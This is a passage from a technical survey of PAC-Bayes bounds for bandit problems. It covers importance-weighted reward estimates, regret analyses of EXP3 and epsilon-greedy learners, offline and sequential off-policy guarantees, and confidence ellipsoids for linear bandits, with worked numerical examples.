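The last logarithm is never negative, so the posterior's KL divergence from the combined prior is at most the weighted average of its divergences from the separate priors. For example, suppose one prior assigns weights 0.9 and 0.1 to two hypotheses, and another assigns 0.1 and 0.9. A uniform posterior has a KL divergence of 0.51 from each prior, but zero from their equally weighted geometric mixture, which is also uniform.

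Recent work uses learned priors in reinforcement learning and other bandit problems. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) introduces an algorithm that updates a shared distribution over policies from task to task by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) studies Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using a random draw from the posterior, and bounds the extra regret from using a learned prior instead of the true distribution of tasks.

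Regret guarantees for methods that learn a prior can depend on how accurate that prior is. *Meta-LinEXP3* (2026) transfers priors between linear contextual bandit tasks in which an adversary chooses the losses. If the prior becomes more accurate over time, the added regret from learning it grows more slowly than the number of tasks. If the tasks are unrelated, the total regret can still grow in proportion to their number.

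## Bandits whose rewards are estimated by reweighting

A bandit learner pulls some arms far more often than others. A PAC-Bayes bound with a single scale parameter for all arms then fits badly, because an arm with ten pulls and an arm with ten thousand need very different values. Importance weighting gives all arms the same sample size by assigning every arm a reward estimate in every round:

$$\hat X_t(a)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)}\,X_t.$$

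If the learner pulled an arm, the reweighted estimate of that arm's reward is the observed reward divided by the probability of pulling the arm, and the estimate is zero for all other arms.

### Unbiased but noisy estimates

Given the history, the learner pulls arm $a$ with probability $\pi_t(a)$, and the reward then has mean $\mu_a$. The reweighted estimate $\hat X_t(a)$ therefore has conditional mean $\pi_t(a)\cdot\mu_a/\pi_t(a)=\mu_a$. Let $\hat R_t(a)$ be the average of the first $t$ estimates. The error $t(\hat R_t(a)-\mu_a)$ is a martingale for any rule that sets positive probabilities from past data, so $\hat R_t(a)$ is unbiased at any fixed round, unlike the sample mean.

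The price is a larger variance. Suppose an arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the learner pulls it with probability 0.1. The estimate is 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5, as it should be, but its variance is 4.75, 19 times that of the reward itself. For any rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\hat X_t(a)^2\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}\bigr]\le\pi_t(a)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_t(a)^2}=\frac1{\pi_t(a)}.$$

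A regret proof compares arm $a$ with the best arm $a^*$. Write $\Delta(a)=\mu_{a^*}-\mu_a$ for the true gap and $\hat\Delta_t(a)=\hat R_t(a^*)-\hat R_t(a)$ for its estimate. In each round at most one of the two estimates differs from zero, so their product vanishes and the second moments simply add up to at most $1/\pi_t(a)+1/\pi_t(a^*)$. If the learner plays every arm with probability at least $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ never increases, the variance sum of the martingale $t(\hat\Delta_t(a)-\Delta(a))$ satisfies

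$$V_t(a)\le\frac{2t}{\varepsilon_t}.$$

### From the variance to a regret bound

*PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* inserts this variance bound into its inequality for martingales. With a uniform prior over the $K$ arms, no posterior has a KL divergence above $\ln K$. Let

$$L_t=\ln K+2\ln(t+1)+\ln\frac2\delta,\qquad\lambda_t=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_tL_t}{2(e-2)t}}.$$

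The middle term of $L_t$ pays for a union bound over rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all distributions $\rho$ over arms and all rounds in which $\varepsilon_t\ge L_t/(2(e-2)t)$,

$$\bigl|\Delta(\rho)-\hat\Delta_t(\rho)\bigr|\le2\sqrt{\frac{2(e-2)L_t}{t\,\varepsilon_t}},$$

where $\Delta(\rho)$ and $\hat\Delta_t(\rho)$ are averages over arms drawn from $\rho$. The proof as printed leaves out the factor $\varepsilon_t$ in $\lambda_t$. With that value the bound would grow like $1/\varepsilon_t$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon_t}$, but the theorem itself is correct.

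The learner plays a Gibbs posterior mixed with uniform exploration:

$$\rho_t(a)\propto e^{\gamma_t\hat R_t(a)},\qquad\pi_{t+1}(a)=(1-K\varepsilon_{t+1})\,\rho_t(a)+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Its regret in round $t+1$ splits into three parts:

$$R(\pi^*)-R(\pi_{t+1})=\bigl[\Delta(\rho_t)-\hat\Delta_t(\rho_t)\bigr]+\hat\Delta_t(\rho_t)+\bigl[R(\rho_t)-R(\pi_{t+1})\bigr].$$

The inequality above bounds the estimation error in the first bracket. The last bracket is the reward lost to exploration, which is at most $K\varepsilon_{t+1}$. For the middle term, the change-of-measure formula implies that $\rho_t$ maximises $\gamma_t\hat R_t(\rho)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)$. The value of this objective at $\rho_t$ is therefore at least its value at a point mass on $a^*$, which is $\gamma_t\hat R_t(a^*)-\ln K$, so $\hat\Delta_t(\rho_t)\le\ln K/\gamma_t$.

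More exploration improves the estimates but costs more reward. The estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t\varepsilon_t}$ and the exploration cost is $K\varepsilon_t$. These balance at $\varepsilon_t=K^{-2/3}t^{-1/3}$. For any $\gamma_t\ge K^{-1/3}t^{1/3}\sqrt{\ln K}$, the regret in round $t+1$ is then at most

$$\Bigl(\frac Kt\Bigr)^{1/3}\Bigl(1+\sqrt{\ln K}+2\sqrt{2(e-2)L_t}\Bigr).$$

Since $\sum_{t\le T}t^{-1/3}\le\frac32T^{2/3}$, the total regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. Letting $\gamma_t$ go to infinity gives the $\varepsilon$-greedy algorithm, which plays the arm with the highest estimate except when it explores.

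The constants are so large that, with ten arms and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on a single round's regret drops below 1, the maximum possible regret, only after about 33,000 rounds.

### Why variance improves the rate

An earlier analysis by Seldin and co-authors used only the range of the estimates and obtained regret of order $K^{1/2}T^{3/4}$. If the learner plays an arm with probability 0.01, the estimate can reach 100, and Hoeffding's lemma allows for a standard deviation of half the range, or 50. But the estimate is nonzero in only one round out of a hundred on average, so its true standard deviation is at most 10. An error bound based on the range shrinks like $1/(\varepsilon_t\sqrt t)$. Balancing that against $K\varepsilon_t$ requires more exploration, $\varepsilon_t=K^{-1/2}t^{-1/4}$, which raises the regret.

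Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, first reached $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ with a prior proportional to $e^{\gamma_t\mu_a}$. The learner does not know this prior, but it appears only in the proof. The uniform prior turned out to be simpler and tighter, reducing the coefficient of $\sqrt{\ln K}$ from about 12.5 to 1. With this uniform prior, however, PAC-Bayes has no advantage over a union bound across arms.

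The best possible worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With ten arms and a million rounds, the three rates are 100,000, about 21,500 and about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The gap between the last two comes from the variance bound $2t/\varepsilon_t$, which holds for every $\rho$, even a point mass on an arm that the learner played only while exploring. The learner's own posterior favours arms that it plays often. Its average variance sum is at most

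$$\sum_{i=1}^t\Bigl(\sum_a\frac{\rho_t(a)}{\pi_i(a)}+\frac1{\pi_i(a^*)}\Bigr).$$

If $\rho_t$ equalled $\pi_i$, the inner sum would be exactly $K$, however small the exploration probability. A variance sum of $2Kt$ would allow $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt{Kt}$ and give regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. But $\rho_t$ is the current posterior and $\pi_i$ is a past policy, and an arm that looks good now may have had a very small probability earlier. Seldin and co-authors could control the variance for arms within $1/\gamma_t$ of the best and the posterior weight of much worse arms, but they could control neither for arms just outside that margin.

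According to Flynn and colleagues, Seldin and other co-authors later proved a $\sqrt{KT}$ bound, up to logarithmic factors, for EXP3, an algorithm that Peter Auer and co-authors designed for rewards chosen by an adversary. The algorithm uses $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt{Kt}$ and $\gamma_t=\sqrt{t\ln K/K}$. The proof of the bound relies on a more refined variance bound that nobody had yet incorporated into a PAC-Bayes analysis when Flynn and colleagues wrote their survey.

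### What the regret bounds are worth in practice

The experiment in *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* tested the conjectured variance on two arms with means 0.5 and 0.6. It compared EXP3 with UCB1 and EXP3.P.1, a variant of EXP3 designed for high-probability guarantees. It included 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds and 100 runs of 10 million rounds.

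The variance sum of EXP3 started slightly above $2Kt$, by a factor of less than two, and settled at about $0.66\cdot2Kt$. This supports the conjecture, but only for one problem with two arms. EXP3 had much lower regret than EXP3.P.1. It matched or beat UCB1 at first but fell behind after about two million rounds. EXP3 pulls the worse arm roughly $\sqrt t$ times because it keeps exploring at a rate of $1/\sqrt{Kt}$. UCB1 pulls it roughly $\ln t/\Delta^2$ times, which is fewer when $\Delta=0.1$ and $t$ exceeds two million.

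Flynn and colleagues ran a broader comparison on bandits with ten arms and rewards of 0 or 1. One arm had a mean of 0.8, and they drew the other means uniformly between 0 and 0.8. They tested $\varepsilon$-greedy and EXP3-like learners, each with the exploration rates derived from the range-based and variance-based bounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the four resulting learners all had much higher regret than EXP3 and UCB1, which had similar regret to each other.

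The bounds did even worse, each exceeding the actual regret by more than a factor of ten and also exceeding the trivial bound, which assumes the largest possible loss in every round. With $\delta=0.05$, the printed formulas for the EXP3-like learners give about 14,200 using the variance and 29,700 using the range, while the largest possible loss over 10,000 rounds is 10,000.

The survey also calculated that EXP3's regret bound would be roughly 4,500 if the conjectured variance bound were proved, compared with an actual regret of about 415. The 4,500 is too low because the survey's formulas multiply the last round's bound by the number of rounds, and the bounds for earlier rounds are larger. Summing the bounds over all rounds gives about 8,000 for EXP3 and increases the other two bounds by factors of up to 3/2 and 4/3. A better proof of the variance bound would therefore fix the rate, but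 the guarantee would still be about twenty times the actual regret.

### Contextual bandits and priors over policies

When there are few arms, $\ln K$ is small and a prior helps little. A prior is more useful in contextual bandits, where the hypotheses are policies that map situations to actions. Seldin and colleagues give the example of choosing one advertisement to show each visitor to a web page, given a great deal of information about the visitor. A learner that used all this information from the start would need impractically many visitors, so it should begin with simple rules and refine them as data accumulate.

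Importance weighting works for policies much as it does for arms. For a deterministic policy $h$, the estimate is

$$\hat R_t(h)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=h(s_i)\}}{\pi_i(A_i\mid s_i)}\,X_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the situation in round $i$. Each reward counts towards every policy that would have chosen the same action, including policies the learner has never played.

Alina Beygelzimer and co-authors proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/\delta)}$ for learning from $N$ experts, each of which recommends actions. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces $\ln N$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)$. With a million experts and a uniform prior $\nu$, this term is $\ln N\approx13.8$ when the posterior $\rho$ puts all its weight on any one expert. If the prior instead puts a tenth of its weight on one plausible expert and spreads the rest evenly, the term falls to $\ln10\approx2.3$ for that expert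 and rises only slightly for the others.

Suppose there are $S$ situations and $K$ actions, and hence $K^S$ deterministic policies. A uniform prior allows a KL divergence of up to $S\ln K$. A better prior first draws at random how many situations each action will cover, then assigns the actions to situations at random subject to those numbers. There are few possible sets of numbers, and few policies for each set in which one action dominates, so simple policies get much more weight. Flynn and colleagues quote the resulting bound,

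$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)\le S\,I_\rho+K\ln S+K\ln K,$$

where $I_\rho$ is the mutual information between situation and action when all situations are equally likely. It measures how much the chosen action reveals about the situation.

For 1,000 situations and five actions, the uniform prior gives up to 1,609 for every policy. The table shows the other prior's bound.

| Policy | Mutual information | Bound on the KL divergence |
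|---|---|---|
| Same action everywhere | 0 | 43 |
| One action in 90% of situations, another in 10% | 0.33 | 368 |
| Each action in a fifth of the situations | 1.61 | 1,652 |

The second prior is far better for simple policies and slightly worse for the most complicated ones, but it does not improve the worst-case regret. In this setting, Flynn and colleagues give a regret bound of order $(KS)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for the uniform prior, while an algorithm by Beygelzimer and co-authors achieves $\sqrt{KST}$. The gap is again due to the loose variance bound.

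### Guarantees from logged data

In the offline problem, a learner must recommend a policy using data that another policy collected. It no longer has to limit the reward it loses by exploring, and it needs only a lower bound on the expected reward of the policy it recommends.

The logging policies $b_i$ may change from round to round, but the learner must know their probabilities. The estimated reward of a policy $\pi$ is then the average of $\pi(A_i)X_i/b_i(A_i)$. If the weights $\pi(A_i)/b_i(A_i)$ never exceed $1/\varepsilon$, Hoeffding's lemma gives, at a fixed sample size $n$ and for all distributions $\rho$ over policies,

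$$R(\rho)\ge\hat R_n(\rho)-\frac{\lambda}{8n\varepsilon^2}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

If the hypotheses are single actions and the prior is the logging policy, maximising the right-hand side means seeking high estimated reward while staying close to the policy that collected the data. Flynn and colleagues point out that several reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, use the same principle. With a uniform prior, the right-hand side instead favours more random policies, as Soft Actor-Critic's objective does.

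The survey also considers bounds that use the variance, and a binary KL bound for the estimate multiplied by $\varepsilon$, which scales it to between 0 and 1. The table shows the guarantees these formulas give for one arm with an estimated reward of 0.8 after 1,000 rounds of uniform logging, with $\delta=0.05$, a uniform prior and the best $\lambda$.

| Bound | 10 arms | 50 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Range (Hoeffding) | 0.29 | below 0 |
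| Variance (Bernstein) | 0.41 | below 0 |
| Binary KL | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Flynn and colleagues found the same order in their experiments. They used 1,000 logged rounds of the bandit described above and 10,000 rounds of a contextual problem. In the contextual problem, the right action was a linear function of the situation and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, while every other action did so with probability 0.2. As the number of actions rose from 2 to 50, all guarantees fell, and the binary KL bound fell most slowly. The policy that maximised this bound also earned the most reward. The dimension of the situation mattered less than the number of actions.

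With the plain estimate, an informative logging policy, one that already favoured good actions, produced worse results than uniform logging. Actions that such a policy rarely takes have very large weights, which loosen the bound for every policy. Capping the weights helped considerably with the informative policy, but not with uniform logging, where no weight is extreme.

In the ten-armed bandit, no learned prior improved on the uniform one. In the contextual problem, learning a prior from half the data and computing the bound on the other half worked best. A differentially private prior, on which any single observation has limited influence, gained almost nothing because the penalty cancelled the benefit once the prior was informative. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance gave better bounds than choosing it from a grid or with a split sample, because the bound changes little near the optimal $\lambda$.

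They then combined the successful components and tested them on four classification datasets. For each example, the learner picked a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. They used half of the data to learn the prior and the weight cap, and the other half to learn the posterior and compute the binary KL bound.

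Flynn and colleagues compared this method with two others that trained networks on most of the data and certified them on the rest. It earned competitive rewards and gave higher guarantees in all cases but one, where it tied with the better competitor. Its best result was an expected reward of 0.94 with a guarantee of 0.91, on the handwritten-digit dataset PenDigits with informative logging. The logging policy came from a classifier trained on a tenth of the labelled data, so most of its weights on good actions were moderate. With uniform logging over ten actions and the same number of examples, no network could have obtained a guarantee that high.

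Importance-weighted bounds work well for policies close to the one that collected the data. A regret bound must also cover the early rounds, when the learner has little data and its policy is still changing, and it must hold for the low exploration probabilities that keep regret small.

### Offline bounds without a scale parameter

Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, remove $\lambda$ from the offline bounds. They sort the possible outcomes by the KL divergence, rounded up to a whole number $k$, and tune $\lambda$ for each $k$ with its own share of $\delta$. For logging probabilities of at least $\varepsilon$, the range-based version reads

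$$\bigl|R(\pi)-\hat R_n(\pi)\bigr|\le\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac{4\pi_0}{3\delta}}{n}},$$

where $\pi_0=3.14\ldots$ is the circle constant. For large KL divergences this is about $\sqrt2$ times the ideally tuned bound. The proof contains a slip, since the shares $6\delta/(\pi_0k^2)$ add up to $\pi_0\delta$ instead of $\delta$. But a later step gives away a factor of two on the logarithm, which more than makes up for this, so the theorem is true.

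With ten arms, 1,000 rounds of uniform logging, $\delta=0.05$ and a point mass on one arm, the new bound is 0.82, compared with 0.55 for ideal tuning. Averaging over $\lambda$ with a normal distribution gives 0.60 in the same example if the distribution's variance suits this sample size, and that bound also holds in every round. The new bound is larger in this example, but it needs no tuning.

The variance-based version needs repair. As printed, it applies only if $n\varepsilon$ is below about 0.53, and in that range the bound always exceeds 1. The cause is that Gouverneur and colleagues require $\lambda\le1$ where the rescaled martingale only requires $\lambda\le n\varepsilon$. The printed constant is also smaller than ideal tuning of their starting inequality would allow. Using the variance bound $1/\varepsilon$ for a single arm and the correct shares of $\delta$, the same argument yields

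$$\bigl|R(\pi)-\hat R_n(\pi)\bigr|\le2\sqrt{\frac{(e-2)\bigl(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac{4\pi_0^2}{3\delta}\bigr)}{n\varepsilon}}$$

as long as the expression in large brackets is at most $(e-2)n\varepsilon$. In the example this gives 0.54, well below the range-based 0.82.

### Policies retrained and redeployed

Companies that run recommendation systems usually deploy a policy, log what happens, retrain on all the data collected so far, and repeat the cycle with the new policy. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026) analyse this cycle in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*. In their setting, policy $\pi_k$ runs for $m$ rounds, and the next policy may depend on all earlier batches.

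Their estimate shrinks large weights smoothly instead of capping them. In terms of rewards between 0 and 1, it replaces $X_i/b_i(A_i\mid s_i)$ by

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda X_i}{b_i(A_i\mid s_i)}\Bigr).$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a reward of 1 logged with probability 0.5 counts as 1.98 instead of 2, and a reward of 1 logged with probability 0.001 counts as 240 instead of 1,000.

The logarithm makes the supermartingale easy to check. For a deterministic policy $h$, the product of the factors

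$$1+\lambda\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=h(s_i)\}\,X_i}{b_i(A_i\mid s_i)}$$

grows in each round by a factor with conditional mean at most $1+\lambda R(h)\le e^{\lambda R(h)}$. Dividing the product by $e^{\lambda nR(h)}$ after $n$ rounds therefore gives a supermartingale. The master theorem then yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after every batch and for all posteriors,

$$R(\rho)\ge\hat R^{\log}_n(\rho)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

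Here $\hat R^{\log}_n$ is the smoothed estimate and $n$ is the number of rounds so far. The bound contains no minimum probability $\varepsilon$. If the logging policy never takes some action, the estimate for policies that take that action is merely too low. In the earlier table's example, the guarantee with the best $\lambda$ is 0.54 for 10 arms and 0.27 for 50 arms. These values are higher than the binary KL bound's 0.48 and 0.19, even though this guarantee covers all batches at once.

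After each batch, the learner picks the posterior with the highest guarantee and deploys the corresponding policy. Let $\rho^*$ be the best available posterior and $\pi^*$ its policy. Haddouche and Sakhi prove that after $k+1$ batches the new policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^kS_j+\frac{2\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(2/\delta)\bigr)}{\lambda(k+1)m}.$$

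If $\pi^*$ is deterministic, $S_j$ is the expected value of the squared reward of the best action divided by the probability that $\pi_j$ takes this action. Only the best policy's variance appears, because the estimate tends to be too low. A bad policy with a noisy estimate is therefore unlikely to be rated highly, so the learner needs an accurate estimate only for the best policy. Retraining reduces $S_j$ when it makes the best action more likely. For example, the squared reward is divided by 0.1 under a uniform policy over ten actions, but by 0.8 under a later policy that takes the best action 80% of the time.

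Suppose every policy in the class takes the best action with probability at least $C$ in every situation. Then $S_j\le1/C$, and $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ makes the shortfall after $n$ rounds of order $1/\sqrt n$. Since $\lambda$ must be fixed beforehand, this rate applies at one chosen horizon. Adding up the shortfalls over $T$ deployments with $n=Tm$ rounds in total bounds the regret by

$$m+\sqrt n\Bigl(\frac1C+2\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\nu)+\ln\frac2\delta\Bigr)(1+\ln T)\Bigr),$$

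which has the square-root rate that the analysis of Seldin and co-authors missed. But the rate depends on $C$ staying constant. If the learner can secure it only by exploring uniformly, with probability $\varepsilon$ for each action, then $C$ is about $\varepsilon$ and exploring costs up to $K\varepsilon$ per round. Choosing the best $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ for this trade-off leads back to regret of order $K^{1/3}n^{2/3}$.

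$S_j$ does not fall to zero even when the deployed policy is optimal, so this method cannot converge faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Haddouche and Sakhi therefore propose a second algorithm that adjusts the estimate and converges faster under additional conditions. In their experiments, their algorithms outperformed single-batch methods and recent sequential methods.

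## Linear bandits and confidence sets for the unknown reward function

Importance weighting gives a learner an estimate of every action's reward, but the estimate is very noisy for actions it rarely takes. If similar actions have similar rewards, the learner can do better by using its experience with one action to predict the reward of another. For example, a news site can use readers' responses to past football articles to estimate how they will respond to a new one.

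The linear bandit is the standard model of this situation. In round $t$ the learner sees the available actions, which may change from round to round, and picks one of them, $A_t$. Each action $a$ has a known feature vector $\phi(a)$ of $d$ numbers. With $\phi_t=\phi(A_t)$, the reward is

$$X_t=\phi_t^\top\theta^*+\xi_t,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of $d$ weights. Given the history and the chosen action, the noise $\xi_t$ has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$. We assume that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that the learner knows a bound $B$ on the length of $\theta^*$. An ordinary bandit with $K$ arms is the special case in which $d=K$ and each arm has its own unit vector. Regret compares the learner's expected reward in each round with that of the best action available in that round.

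### Playing the action with the highest plausible reward

Suppose that after round $t$ the learner has a set $\Theta_t$ of parameters that are still plausible. It can then compute an upper confidence limit for every action,

$$U_t(a)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta_t}\phi(a)^\top\theta,$$

and play the available action for which this limit is highest. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. An action can have a high limit because the data suggest a high reward or because the learner knows little about it. In the second case, playing it shrinks the set of plausible parameters, so the learner does not repeat the mistake for long.

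The rule turns the bandit problem into a problem of constructing confidence sequences for $\theta^*$, and smaller sets mean less wasted exploration.

### The confidence ellipsoid

The learner estimates $\theta^*$ by regularised least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors plus $\alpha\|\theta\|^2$ for some $\alpha>0$. The solution is

$$\hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^t\phi_sX_s,\qquad V_t=\alpha I+\sum_{s=1}^t\phi_s\phi_s^\top.$$

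The matrix $V_t$ records how much the learner has explored each direction. Let $S_t=\xi_1\phi_1+\dots+\xi_t\phi_t$, which is a martingale with vector values. Substituting the model for $X_s$ gives

$$\hat\theta_t-\theta^*=V_t^{-1}(S_t-\alpha\theta^*).$$

Write $\|v\|_A=\sqrt{v^\top Av}$ for the length of a vector $v$ measured with a positive definite matrix $A$. The triangle inequality then yields

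$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{V_t}\le\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}+\sqrt\alpha\,B.$$

The last term is the error that regularisation causes by pulling the estimate towards zero. To bound the noise term $\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, used the method of mixtures. For a fixed direction $u$, the sub-Gaussian condition makes

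$$L_t(u)=\exp\Bigl(u^\top S_t-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{s=1}^t(u^\top\phi_s)^2\Bigr)$$

a supermartingale, because the learner chooses $\phi_t$ before it sees $\xi_t$. The best $u$ depends on where the noise happened to push $S_t$, so we average over $u$, as we did earlier over $\lambda$, with a normal distribution of mean zero and covariance $I/(\alpha\sigma^2)$. Together with the density, the exponent becomes

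$$u^\top S_t-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}u^\top V_tu=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|S_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Bigl\|u-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}V_t^{-1}S_t\Bigr\|^2_{V_t}.$$

Only the last term depends on $u$, and it integrates like a normal density. The average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^d}{\det V_t}}\,\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|S_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\Bigr),$$

which is again a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in all rounds,

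$$\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det V_t}{\alpha^d}}.$$

This is the self-normalised bound, so called because the matrix that measures $S_t$ comes from the same feature vectors as $S_t$ itself. The plausible parameters therefore form an ellipsoid around the estimate:

$$\Theta_t=\bigl\{\theta:\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t\bigr\},\qquad\beta_t=\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det V_t}{\alpha^d}}+\sqrt\alpha\,B.$$

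For a single arm, the self-normalised bound reduces to the Gaussian-mixture bound from the section on tuning. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' printed corollary for all rounds multiplies by the determinant of $\alpha I$ where it should divide by it, but their proof has the correct expression.

### The same bound from a Gaussian posterior

The change-of-measure formula gives the same result and shows what the determinant measures. The hypotheses are now the directions $u$, with the normal distribution above as the prior $\nu$. For the posterior we take

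$$\rho_t=\mathcal N\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}V_t^{-1}S_t,\ \frac{1}{\sigma^2}V_t^{-1}\Bigr).$$

Inserting this into the master theorem and using the formula for the KL divergence between two normal distributions, we find that the trace terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_{u\sim\rho_t}[\log L_t(u)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\nu)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|S_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}-\frac12\log\frac{\det V_t}{\alpha^d}.$$

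The theorem bounds the left-hand side by $\log(1/\delta)$, and rearranging gives exactly the self-normalised bound because $\rho_t$ attains the maximum in the change-of-measure formula. The learner could not compute $\rho_t$, since $S_t$ contains the unknown noise, but the theorem still applies because it holds for all posteriors.

If $g_1,\dots,g_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\sum_s\phi_s\phi_s^\top$, the log-determinant equals $\sum_i\log(1+g_i/\alpha)$. Each direction thus adds to the bound according to how far the data narrow the posterior in that direction. The eigenvalues sum to at most $t$, and the logarithm is concave, so

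$$\log\frac{\det V_t}{\alpha^d}\le d\log\Bigl(1+\frac{t}{\alpha d}\Bigr).$$

The radius $\beta_t$ therefore grows at most like $\sqrt{d\log t}$.

### An example with three actions

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma=1/2$, and let $B=\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Three actions have the feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The learner has played the first action 99 times for a total reward of 50, the second 24 times for a total of 10, and the third never. Then $V_t$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 25, the estimate is $\hat\theta_t=(0.5,0.4)$, and

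$$\beta_t=\tfrac12\sqrt{2\log20+\log2500}+1\approx2.86.$$

Maximising over the ellipsoid gives $U_t(a)=\phi(a)^\top\hat\theta_t+\beta_t\|\phi(a)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$.

| Action | Times played | Estimated reward | $\|\phi(a)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 99 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.79 |
| $(0,1)$ | 24 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.97 |
| $(0.6,0.8)$ | 0 | 0.62 | 0.171 | 1.11 |

The learner next plays the third action for the first time. Even before doing so, it has a better estimate of that action's reward than of the second action's.

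Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare their ellipsoid with an earlier one by Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade. With the same data, the formula they quote for the earlier ellipsoid's radius gives about 62 instead of 2.86, which would put every upper limit far above 1.

### From the ellipsoid to a regret bound

Let $A_t^*$ be the best action available in round $t$. If $\theta^*$ lies in $\Theta_{t-1}$, then

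$$\phi(A_t^*)^\top\theta^*\le U_{t-1}(A_t^*)\le U_{t-1}(A_t)\le\phi_t^\top\theta^*+2\beta_{t-1}\|\phi_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}.$$

This is the same chain of inequalities as for ordinary bandits. The proof uses time-uniformity here. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sets contain $\theta^*$ in every round, so the chain holds for all $t$ simultaneously. It also matters that the ellipsoid covers all actions at once, because the learner chooses $A_t$ after seeing the data.

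The regret in round $t$ is therefore at most $2\beta_{t-1}w_t$, where $w_t=\|\phi_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. To add up the $w_t$, we use the determinant again. Adding $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ to $V_{t-1}$ multiplies its determinant by $1+w_t^2$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\log(1+w_t^2)=\log\frac{\det V_T}{\alpha^d}\le d\log\Bigl(1+\frac{T}{\alpha d}\Bigr).$$

If $\alpha\ge1$, then $w_t^2\le1$, and on this range $w_t^2\le\log(1+w_t^2)/\log2$. Since $\beta_t$ never decreases, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

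$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le2\beta_T\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t\le2\beta_T\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t^2}\le2\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{dT}{\log2}\log\Bigl(1+\frac{T}{\alpha d}\Bigr)}.$$

Both $\beta_T$ and the last square root contain a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, so the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T\log T$. The best possible worst-case rate is $d\sqrt T$. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, which may be infinite.

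With two features and the constants of the example, the bound is about 3,400 after 10,000 rounds and 47,000 after a million. It falls below the largest possible loss after about 650 rounds. With 20 features, the bound is about 18,000 after 10,000 rounds, which still exceeds the largest possible loss, and about 299,000 after a million.

The regret bound improves if the best action's expected reward exceeds every other action's by at least $\Delta$. Each round's regret is then either zero or at least $\Delta$, so it is at most its square divided by $\Delta$. Summing the squares gives a regret bound of order $d^2\log^2T/\Delta$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sharpen this to $(\log T+d\log\log T)^2/\Delta$ for a fixed set of actions. Their bound is smaller because a learner that plays the best action most of the time adds to $V_t$ almost entirely in one direction, so the determinant of $V_t$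 grows more slowly than in the worst case.

The bound can also be applied to ordinary bandits with $K$ arms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret then never exceeds a constant that depends on $K$, $\delta$ and the gaps between the arms. This is consistent with the classical result that expected regret must grow like $\log T$. Expected regret includes the runs where the bound fails, and keeping their contribution small requires $\delta$ of about $1/T$, which makes the regret bound grow like $\log T$.

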